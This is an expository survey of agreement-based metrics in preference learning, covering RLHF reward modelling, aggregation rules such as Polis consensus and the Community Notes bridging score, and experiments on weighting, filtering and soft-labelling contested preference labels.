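# Agreement-based metrics as reward signals in preference learning

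## What a preference label does in training, and where agreement could enter

Agreement-based metrics are scores that rise as several judgements of the same text converge. The judgements may come from people, from the positions that parties take in a dispute, or from language models. Preference learning usually trains a system on records of which of two outputs a rater preferred, and agreement scores can supplement or replace those records. Human raters often disagree. The standard method reduces their disagreement to a single number per output, and much of the interest in agreement scores comes from the information this loses.

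### The standard training loop

These scores modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of several stages that now follow a model's initial training on web text. In other stages, the model imitates written examples or earns rewards for answers that a program can check. RLHF starts from a model that already follows instructions and has three steps.

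The model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. This choice is the preference label. Developers ask for choices because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early version of the loop for language models. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. They collected 5,000 choices for tasks about writing style and 60,000 for summarising.

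Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for an output y to a prompt x. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, given the prompt. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if y₁ scores 1 higher and 88% if y₁ scores 2 higher. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. This is done by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the output the rater chose and y₂ is the one the rater rejected.

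The last step trains the policy, the language model itself, to produce outputs that score well without moving far from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this step. E is the average over prompts and the policy's outputs for them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same outputs. If every output the policy now writes is twice as likely as it was under π₀, the KL is log 2, or about 0.69. The positive constant β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from π₀. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them close to the original model's text, where the reward model's scores are meaningful because people labelled only text of that kind. In their style tasks it also kept the text coherent,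 which the raters had not judged.

According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 written examples to teach instruction-following, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, but the label serves the same purpose.

### What pooling hides

Suppose 100 raters compare outputs A and B, and 60 prefer A. The best-fitting reward gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41, in A's favour. The fitted reward doesn't distinguish between the different situations that could produce this split. All 100 raters might be close to indifferent, and would split in similar proportions next week with different people on each side. The 40 might have misread the prompt. Or the 60 might have slightly liked A's tone while the 40 found A insulting.

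Asking raters how strongly they feel helps only a little. Meta added a margin to the loss for strong preferences when training Llama 2, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed it after its benefit shrank at larger scale. A margin reflects how strongly one output is preferred to another, so developers still have to compare raters' answers to measure how much they differ.

Policy training can then widen the majority's lead. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If A and B are the only candidates and start out equally likely, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β. The policy reproduces the raters' 60 to 40 split at β = 1, but writes A about 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call this preference collapse, in which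 the majority view becomes more dominant in the model than among the raters and outputs become less diverse.

How much harm this does depends on what lies behind the disagreement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the general case, which they call hidden context: anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled labels ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of beating the other options. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that may or may not mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say 80% of users are well off and find the information a small nuisance, at a cost of 1 unit each, while for the other 20%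 it is worth 20 units. Mentioning the grant gains 3.2 units per user on average, yet 80% of the labels go against it, so the reward model learns to score it down. (The 80% is theirs; the units are only for illustration.)

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, even with unlimited data, no deterministic method given only anonymous comparisons can recover average benefit in every case. But they showed that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden influences amount to independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every output. The case for doing something about disagreement therefore rests largely on the empirical question of whether it is mostly noise.

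Some disagreement between labellers is clearly noise. When choosing among four outputs, researchers on the Ziegler team agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, though they shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent. Later evidence points more towards systematic causes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and traced most cases to causes such as underspecified requests and differing tastes in style. This undercuts the assumption that disagreement is noise, but not every split is a clash of values, because an underspecified request can divide people who would agree if somebody clarified it.

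In a small experiment, hidden disagreement also affected safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, and tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A reward model fitted to the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 3.7% of the prompts; one fitted to both halves did so on 25.1%. They then fitted a model that predicts a spread of scores for each output, and ranked outputs by the bottom of the spread. The better version of this method cut the 25.1% rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The spread therefore contained usable information that the pooled score had lost. However, the conflict was between two sets of instructions, not groups of people, and they tested the reward models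 without training a policy on them.

### Where agreement can enter

A developer can bring agreement into the loop at the labels, at the reward, or after the model has finished writing.

Agreement can be applied to the labels as a weight or a correction. If several people have rated each pair, the dataset can store the share who chose A, 0.6 in the example above, instead of the majority's choice, or the loss can give contested pairs less weight. With a single reward model, storing the share matters mainly when the dataset would otherwise keep one majority vote per pair, which records a 60–40 split and a unanimous vote identically. If the dataset keeps every label, 60 for A and 40 for B already produce the gap of 0.41. Halpern and colleagues fit a small set of reward models, chosen so that the proportion that score A higher matches the proportion of raters who prefer A. They also point out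 that all such methods are limited because infinitely many mixtures of raters could have produced the same vote shares. A score that depends on who agreed with whom therefore needs rater identities as well as counts.

The agreement score can also be the reward, or one term in it, replacing r(x, y) in the penalised objective. This use puts the score under the most optimisation pressure, because every training update pushes the policy towards outputs that raise the score. In *KnowRL* (2025), for example, a model judges several times whether it can do a task. The reward, which uses no human ratings, is the share of those judgements that match the majority verdict, so 8 matching judgements out of 10 give a reward of 0.8.

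The third option is to leave training alone and use agreement to choose among finished outputs. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n outputs to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of outputs that users see without changing the model's weights. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. The result is about 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n they tried. They warn against using KL to compare selection with reinforcement learning, which produces a much larger KL for a similar improvement. If a developer fine-tunes the model on the selected outputs, a procedure known as rejection sampling, the selection rule becomes a training signal.

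### Who or what is agreeing

The most familiar kind of agreement is among people, when several raters judge the same output and reach the same verdict. A second kind is among the positions stated in a negotiation or debate. *SoCRATES* (2026), an evaluation of language models as mediators, scores how far the parties to a dispute have converged on each topic. It scores one stretch of conversation at a time, because nobody can tell whether a position has met with agreement until someone responds to it. The reference scores are the average of two graduate students' ratings. These two kinds of agreement need separate numbers, because the students could agree completely that the parties remain far apart. A third kind, agreement among model outputs, as in *KnowRL*, measures the consistency of a single system. Ten samples from one model share the same training and many of the same blind spots, so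 they should not count as ten independent opinions.

Agreement on an output also differs from the reliability of the raters, although the same ratings are often used to measure both. Raters are reliable if they, or others like them, would give the same answers again. Careful raters can split three to two on a political statement every time they are asked. Raters can also agree because they all carelessly pick the longer text. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the average Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 at full agreement, was 0.33. The researchers interpret disagreement as a sign that an item is difficult, because a language model acting as judge matched the winning human label more closely where the humans agreed more. That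 seems reasonable, but the pattern would look the same if the items were contested and not difficult. A developer can't tell from a low kappa alone whether to retrain the raters, rewrite the question or treat the split as real.

Agreement does not guarantee that an answer is correct. Lambert contrasts asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better with asking who the president of the United States is. People's preferences may be all there is to find out about the poems, but a unanimous panel can be wrong about the president. A model can also give the same false answer ten times out of ten and receive the full reward for consistency. Human raters can share a shortcut as well. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people, possibly because some of them checked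 for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues warned that fitting the raters' judgements did not show that those judgements captured what mattered.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising a measured score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. To measure this, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for true human judgement. They used it to label comparisons, fitted smaller reward models to those labels, and optimised outputs against the smaller models; the true score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the word only for the range where the true score strictly falls as the measured score rises. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples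 of the same task. An over-optimised policy may score well on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of the intended quality.

The number of comparisons limits how far a policy can usefully move. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, fit this closely. If the law held for human raters, collecting agreement data by asking five people about each of 60,000 pairs, instead of one person about each of 300,000, would lower the attainable gain by only about 7%. But the law assumes that all the labels reflect one true reward, and persistent disagreement among raters is a reason to doubt that.

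An agreement score is meant to measure genuine agreement, where people accept an output, understand it in the same way, and would still accept it on reflection. A vague sentence that each side reads in its own favour can win everyone's approval without genuine agreement.

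## How an agreement score is calculated

An agreement score starts from a table of judgements, with a row for each rater and a column for each output. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns one column into a single number. Some rules use only the numbers in the column, while others also use each rater's group or their judgements of other outputs.

### Mean, minimum, product and threshold

Suppose group X has six members, group Y has four, and approval runs from 0 to 1. An approval could be a position on a slider or a model's estimate of the probability that a person would say yes. Every member of X approves statement A at 0.95, and every member of Y approves it at 0.20. For statement B, approval is 0.65 for every member of X and 0.60 for every member of Y.

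| Aggregation rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the ten people | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two groups' approvals | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Share of people at 0.5 or above | 60% | 100% |
| Share of people at 0.7 or above | 60% | 0% |

A wins on the mean because X's enthusiasm outweighs Y's dislike. The mean is calculated from only the ten numbers, and it would be the same if all ten people had approved A at 0.65. It also depends on who took part. With five people in X instead of six, B would win 0.63 to 0.62.

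The minimum is the approval of the least satisfied person, which economists call egalitarian welfare. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use it to choose a single consensus statement, on the grounds that such a statement should be agreeable to everyone. The other approvals don't affect the score, so B would still score 0.60 if everyone in X approved it fully. Because the minimum depends on the lowest rating alone, it is sensitive to noise. If each rater has a 5% chance of misreading the question and answering 0, the chance of at least one zero is about 40% with ten raters and over 99% with a hundred. Taking the minimum over group averages reduces the problem but requires someone to define the groups.

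The product, or Nash welfare, falls between the two. Low approval from anyone lowers it sharply, but higher approval from others still raises it. Approvals must not be negative, since two people at −2 and −3 would produce a positive score of 6. The result can also depend on whether the product is taken over groups or over people. In the example, B wins either way, but if X grew to twelve members, A would win on the product over people, while B would still win on the product over groups.

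Blair and Larson use the product to choose a lottery over statements. They rely on a known result that the lottery with the highest product is stable, meaning that no coalition can object to it. A coalition can object if its members could assign only their proportional share of the probability and leave none of themselves worse off and at least one better off. Always choosing A fails this test because group Y, with 40% of the people, could assign its 40% share to B. That would be worth 0.24 to each member, compared with the 0.20 they get from A.

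The scale used to measure approval can change which rule a developer is using. Blair and Larson represent each person by a language model that imitates that person's viewpoint, and measure approval by the probability that this model would write the statement. Multiplying these probabilities ranks statements in the same order as adding their logarithms, so a developer who averages log-probabilities across people is applying the product rule to the probabilities. The minimum doesn't have this ambiguity, because applying the same increasing function to everyone's numbers doesn't change its ranking. It does require that a score of 0.6 means the same for every person.

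A threshold rule counts the people whose approval reaches a set level, regardless of how far above or below it they are. The choice of level can greatly change the result. In the table, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 takes B from everyone's support to nobody's. A second threshold can then apply to the share of people who reach the first. Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts, began this way in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", according to *The Making of Community Notes* by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues. If nine in ten of a note's raters come from one political side, they can meet that threshold without a single "helpful" rating from the other.

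### Group-informed consensus in Polis

Polis is an open-source website for public consultations, and governments including Taiwan's have used it. Participants write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on comments by others. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe a score called group-aware consensus, or group-informed consensus in some later work. It is a product over opinion groups:

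C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …, where P(g, c) = (1 + agree votes on c in group g) / (2 + all votes on c in group g)

The 1 and the 2 are pseudo-counts. They set P to one half when a group has not voted, and they stop one or two votes from producing extreme values, so a single "agree" gives 2/3 instead of 1. With 600 people in X and 400 in Y, the pseudo-counts hardly matter, and the scores for A and B are again 0.19 and 0.39. On this definition, a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement, because both add only to the denominator.

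Some scores look odd if read as levels of support. With two groups, a comment with no votes scores 0.25, which is higher than the 0.24 for a comment with 60 "agree" votes out of 100 in one group and 40 out of 100 in the other. The score also depends on the number of groups. An approval of 0.8 in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The score is therefore more useful for ranking comments with many votes within one consultation than for comparing consultations.

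Polis groups participants by how they voted. It codes votes as +1, −1 or 0 for a pass, and leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven comments. It fills each gap with the average vote on that comment. It then places each participant on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a method for summarising many columns of numbers in a few. Filling gaps with averages pushes people who voted rarely towards the centre, so Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of comments and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the comments ends up twice as far from the centre as before. Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that gives the most clearly separated clusters.

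### Why kappa and alpha don't score a single output

The usual statistics for agreement among raters answer a different question from the rules above. Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items to which both raters gave the same label. The chance term pₑ is the share expected if each rater had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two raters agree on 84 of 100 outputs. If each rater approved 50, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.68. If each approved 90, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.11.

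Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to tables with gaps, and to numerical scales as well as labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, with each item weighted by its number of ratings. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. For labels, disagreement is 0 if the two ratings match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference.

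Alpha and kappa both need a set of items to estimate chance agreement. With only one output in the dataset, Dₒ and Dₑ use the same pairs of ratings. Alpha is then 0 for any split, whether nine to one or five to five, and undefined (0/0) when the raters are unanimous. Kappa has the same problem. Calculating either statistic over a batch of outputs gives a valid number, but a policy in training would get no information about which outputs raised or lowered it.

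A developer could adapt alpha by taking the expected disagreement, Dₑ, from a large reference set and calculating the observed disagreement for one output at a time. If Dₑ is 0.5 and ten raters split eight to two, 16 of the 45 pairs of raters disagree, so the output scores 1 − (16/45)/0.5, or about 0.29. Ten rejections would score 1, the same as ten approvals, because alpha, like kappa, measures consistency rather than approval. To serve as a reward, the adapted score would need a separate term for approval.

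### The bridging score

A bridging score counts support only so far as it comes from people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, developed the version that replaced the 84% rule. They adapted matrix factorisation, a technique that recommendation systems use to predict how someone will rate a film from that person's other ratings. The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

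r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Ratings are 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", with 0.5 for the "somewhat helpful" option added later. Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain the terms in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. The global intercept, μ, is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient the individual rater is. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the note's score, and it covers the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. A film site would use the whole prediction to personalise recommendations, but Community Notes shows everyone the result of the same i_n.

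Nobody tells the model who is on which side. It estimates all the terms together from the ratings, by minimising a regularised loss:

Σ (r − μ − i_u − i_n − f_u · f_n)² + λ_i (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + λ_f (‖f_u‖² + ‖f_n‖²)

The first part is the squared prediction error, summed over the ratings that exist. The rest is regularisation, which penalises large values so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme estimate. In the original version λ_i was 0.15 and λ_f was 0.03, so intercepts were penalised five times as heavily as factors. The fit therefore explains as much as it can by viewpoint, and uses the note's intercept only for what is left.

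The score is easiest to understand for one note, with the raters' terms fixed and no penalties. Subtract μ and i_u from each rating and call the remainder y. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, point out that finding the note's two numbers now amounts to fitting a straight line, with the raters' factors on the horizontal axis. When there is one viewpoint dimension, the usual least-squares formulas give

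f_n = cov(f_u, y) / var(f_u)
i_n = mean(y) − f_n · mean(f_u)

The slope of the line is the note's factor, and the intercept, i_n, is the note's score. The score is the extra approval the model predicts from a rater who leans neither way (f_u = 0).

In a simple example, μ is 0.5 and all user intercepts are zero. Eight raters at f = +1 rate a note 1, and two raters at f = −1 rate it 0. Subtracting μ leaves remainders of +0.5 for the eight and −0.5 for the two. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.5 and a height of 0 at f = 0. The note therefore has a bridging score of 0 despite 80% approval, because viewpoint accounts for all of its support. If all ten raters give it a 1, every remainder is +0.5, the line is flat, and the score is 0.5.

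With camps at +1 and −1, the camp sizes cancel out, and the score is the mean of the two camps' average approvals, minus μ. Statement A from the earlier example scores (0.95 + 0.20)/2 − 0.5 = 0.075, and B scores 0.125. B wins, as it does on the minimum and the product, but here it wins because its mean is higher. A third statement with approvals of 1.00 and 0.30 would score 0.15 and beat B, although it loses to B on the other two rules. The unpenalised bridging score removes the larger camp's advantage, but it doesn't penalise a gap between the camps.

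Selvam and colleagues show that a "not helpful" rating from an extreme rater can sometimes tilt the fitted line so that its height at zero goes up, whereas such a rating would never raise an average.

The calculation above took the raters' positions as given, but in the full fit the ratings alone can't determine where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. Adding a constant c to every f_u and subtracting c · f_n from every i_n leaves all the predictions unchanged. If the eight raters were at +0.4 and the two at −1.6, the same distance apart as before, the same ten ratings would give the note a score of 0.3, which is its mean approval minus μ. The penalties determine where zero lies. The penalty on rater factors pulls zero toward the average rater, and so toward the larger camp, while the penalty on note intercepts pulls it toward a position that keeps those intercepts small. The score can correct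 for a lopsided set of raters on one note, but if the whole pool of raters is lopsided, the correction depends on how these penalties balance.

### What regularisation does to the score

Regularisation pulls the score towards zero, most strongly for notes with few ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give the formula for a note whose factor is held fixed:

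i_n = Σ d / (n + λ)

Here d is each rating minus the sum of μ, the rater's intercept and the viewpoint term, n is the number of ratings, and λ is the penalty on the note's intercept. Without λ, the formula gives an ordinary average. According to Selvam and colleagues, X multiplies the penalties by the average number of ratings per note across the dataset. The filtered Birdwatch data averaged 18 ratings per note, so λ_i = 0.15 would give a penalty of 2.7 on the note's intercept, and λ_f = 0.03 a penalty of 0.54 on its factor. The table applies these penalties to ten ratings, keeping μ at 0.5 and the raters' terms fixed.

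| Ten raters and their ratings | Score without penalties | Score with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at +1 rate 1, two at −1 rate 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Eight at +1 and two at −1, all rate 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Five at +1 and five at −1, all rate 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Ten at +1, all rate 1 | undetermined | 0.08 |

The last row shows why the heavier penalty on intercepts matters. When all ten raters are at +1, any intercept and factor that add up to 0.5 fit the ratings perfectly, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the note is good or merely partisan. The penalties push almost all of the support into the factor, because the penalty on it is lighter. When the raters are evenly divided, there is nothing for the factor to explain, and the score is 5/12.7, or 0.39. The split note in the first row scores slightly higher because shrinking its factor leaves a little of the majority's support unexplained.

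A note usually needs a score of at least 0.40 for publication. None of the notes in the table would reach that, though twelve unanimous raters, six from each side, would take a note to 0.41. Wojcik and colleagues set this threshold and a lower one of −0.08. Notes at or below the lower threshold count as "not helpful", and notes between the two need more ratings. In data from January 2025 that Selvam and colleagues analysed, the median score among recent notes was 0.24. With μ at 0.5, a score of 0.40 means a predicted rating of 0.90 from a neutral rater, so the threshold is not an approval rate. A different μ or penalty would change that prediction, so a developer who used the formula on chatbot answers would have to set a new threshold.

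After accounting for viewpoint, the formula also gives every included rater the same influence on i_n, so someone who rates at random counts as much as someone who checks the sources. To address this, Wojcik and colleagues fitted the model once, dropped raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of the resulting labels, and fitted it again. Goyal and colleagues instead replace i_n with ρ_u · i_n, where ρ_u is an estimate of how closely each rater's ratings follow note quality. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. They measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates, so a model that settled quickly on the wrong answer could still score well. Their version was also more accurate in simulations where they knew each note's true quality, though the simulated bad raters were of the kinds that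 ρ_u can detect.

### Groups, dimensions and missing ratings

Unlike the mean and the threshold share, the product over groups requires dividing people into groups, and someone has to decide whether people declare their group or the system infers it. Declared groups, such as political parties, are easy to explain, but the designer has to choose in advance which division matters. Inferred groups avoid that choice. Baxter and colleagues stress that Community Notes infers viewpoints only from how people have rated notes, with no political axis defined beforehand. The inferred division is whatever happened to split raters on the items they saw, so it may not correspond to any group that people would recognise.

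Inference also involves a choice between clusters and continuous positions. With clusters, the result can depend on where the boundaries fall. If the Polis algorithm divided X into three groups with identical approvals and left Y as one, A would score 0.95³ × 0.20 = 0.17 and B would score 0.65³ × 0.60 = 0.16. A would now win, although no one's approval had changed. The minimum over groups would still favour B. Community Notes avoids this problem by placing raters on a continuous scale, but it assumes that approval changes linearly along that scale.

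That scale has one dimension. In the Birdwatch data, adding a second reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Wojcik and colleagues left it out, though they expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew. X still uses only one dimension. Selvam and colleagues argue that extra dimensions might pick up differences in tone or humour, which the system would then reward notes for bridging. Goyal and colleagues add that most raters score fewer than 1% of notes, too few to locate them reliably on several scales. They also cite research finding that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US Congress votes. Legislators vote under party discipline on an agenda that party leaders control, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary people rating text on any subject, or about countries with many parties.

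Leaving out a dimension can hide a minority's objections. If 10% of the people in each political camp live in rural areas, and all of them reject a note that everyone else finds helpful, approval is 90% in both camps. With μ at 0.5 and no penalties, the note scores 0.40, and the model treats the rural raters' objections as random noise. A second dimension could reveal the pattern if the rural raters had also disagreed with everyone else on enough other notes.

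The last choice is how to handle missing ratings. In the Birdwatch pilot, the median note had four ratings. Wojcik and colleagues kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, which left 7,088 of 15,368 notes and 3,261 of 7,544 raters. Averaging only the votes cast amounts to assuming that people who didn't vote would have voted like those who did. Polis makes this assumption when it fills in missing votes for its opinion map, but its consensus formula starts each group's agreement rate at one half. The bridging model is fitted only to existing ratings, but because it estimates each rater's viewpoint, it can allow for one side having rated a note more than the other. It can't yet place a new rater, and Goyal and colleagues note that the regularization penalty makes such a person look neutral until they have rated enough notes.

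None of the formulas corrects for which members of a side choose to rate a note. People in the pilot mostly rated notes on posts they came across in ordinary use, so an author's followers were more likely than others to rate notes on that author's posts. If only the angriest members of a side rate a note, the model treats their ratings as typical of everyone with their viewpoint.

During policy training, the whole column is empty because nobody has rated the output the model has just written. Either people rate it, which is slow, or another model predicts their ratings. Li and colleagues propose predicting the ratings of many different types of user, calculating i_n from those predictions, and using i_n as the reward. The reward then depends on the accuracy of the predictions as well as on the formula.

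## Using rater agreement to weight or correct preference labels

In the most modest use of agreement, developers still train a reward model on preference labels as usual, but they use the raters' agreement to decide how much each label counts or what the label should be. People have already rated these outputs, so nobody has to predict a rating for new text. The drawback is that several people must judge each pair.

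### How a 5–0 and a 3–2 vote enter the loss

Suppose five raters compare outputs A and B, and let d = r(x, A) − r(x, B) be the gap between the reward model's scores. The table shows what votes of 5–0 and 3–2 for A add to the Bradley–Terry loss, first with one majority label per pair and then with four adjustments. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes to increase d when d = 1. Negative numbers mean that training decreases d.

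| Method | Loss for 5–0 | Loss for 3–2 | Push, 5–0 | Push, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | −log σ(d) | −log σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Dropping split votes | −log σ(d) | none | 0.27 | 0 |
| Weighting by agreement | −log σ(d) | −0.2 log σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Share of votes | −log σ(d) | −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d) | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − 1) | −log σ(d − 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.31 |

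Weighting multiplies each pair's loss by a number that rises with agreement, here the winning side's lead divided by the number of votes. Raters can also be weighted, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes voting schemes that give more weight to raters with higher estimated reliability. Weighting a pair doesn't change its target, so the loss for the 3–2 pair still falls as the reward gap grows. With enough training, the reward model could become as decisive about that pair as about the unanimous one. The weights matter when comparisons conflict. For example, ten pairs in which the longer answer won 3–2 count as much as two in which the shorter answer won 5–0.

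Replacing the label with the share of votes, known as a soft label, changes the training target. For a pair with a 3–2 vote, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.41, and training pulls a larger gap back towards that value. Soft labels can also include ties. For one of its datasets, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so three votes for A, one for B and one tie would give A a soft label of 0.7.

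But five votes give only a rough estimate of the share. Five raters agree unanimously about 9% of the time on a pair that would split the whole population 60 to 40. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), which used image labels, training on individual votes worked better than training on shares when there were few votes per image. The two methods did equally well with full vote counts, and sampling one vote at a time has the same expected loss as using the share.

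A margin requires the chosen output to lead by an extra amount, m. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, calculated it from n votes, not from one rater's strength of preference as in Llama 2:

m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

This gives a margin of 1 for a 5–0 vote and 0.2 for a 3–2 vote. As the table shows, the margin widens the gap more than a plain majority label does in both cases. It distinguishes agreed pairs from contested ones by widening the gap more for agreed pairs, and it never narrows a gap.

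### Tests of filtering, margins and soft labels

Developers have often dropped contested comparisons. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of training methods, Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences in 2022 and gave all the others equal weight. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, also excluded samples with high disagreement.

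Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how rater agreement in the training data affects the accuracy of reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. From an existing collection of 64,832 judgements, they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons, using only comparisons with more than one rater. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one reproduced the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested the models on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the set that reproduced the original spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate.

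They also checked the reward models' scores against expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlation for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
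| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarising model, and measured ROUGE, the overlap in wording between its summaries and reference summaries. The spread set again did best, until the model began to overfit, and the low-agreement set did worst. The high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three ROUGE measures. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is plainly better, so a reward model that learns only from those pairs may pick up superficial differences.

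This is weaker evidence for keeping disagreement than it first appears. The paper reports that the random sample had a spread of agreement close to that of the spread set, yet the two differ by 0.34 on factual consistency. A good part of the variation in the table may therefore come from which 2,000 pairs each set happened to contain. ROUGE also doesn't measure whether people prefer the summaries.

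A more recent experiment found that filtering made almost no difference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chat product, describes reward models trained on pairs of replies, where three people had judged which reply in each pair was more engaging. On unanimous test pairs, accuracy was 70.9% after training on unanimous pairs only, 70.6% with every conflicting label included, and 71.0% with one randomly chosen label per pair. Without this training it was 66.8%. A developer has to buy three labels to learn that a pair is unanimous, and the same money could buy one label each for three pairs.

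Agreement was more useful for testing than for training. When the team scored the same models against single random labels, accuracy was 59–60% with or without the training, because noise in the test labels hid the improvement. They warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too. The high-agreement set's lead on factual consistency in the summarisation study weakly supports this.

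The evidence for margins comes from a small test. Padmakumar and colleagues considered it too expensive to collect new human votes, so they sampled ten judgements per training pair from Llama 3 70B. For 150 test pairs, three people estimated how ten people would vote. Adding the margin raised the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers, but left it at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. On the 50 pairs from datasets that the reward model had not trained on, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

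The formula is flawed because it ignores which side the synthetic votes favour. If all ten disagree with the human label, the loss still applies the full margin in favour of the human's choice.

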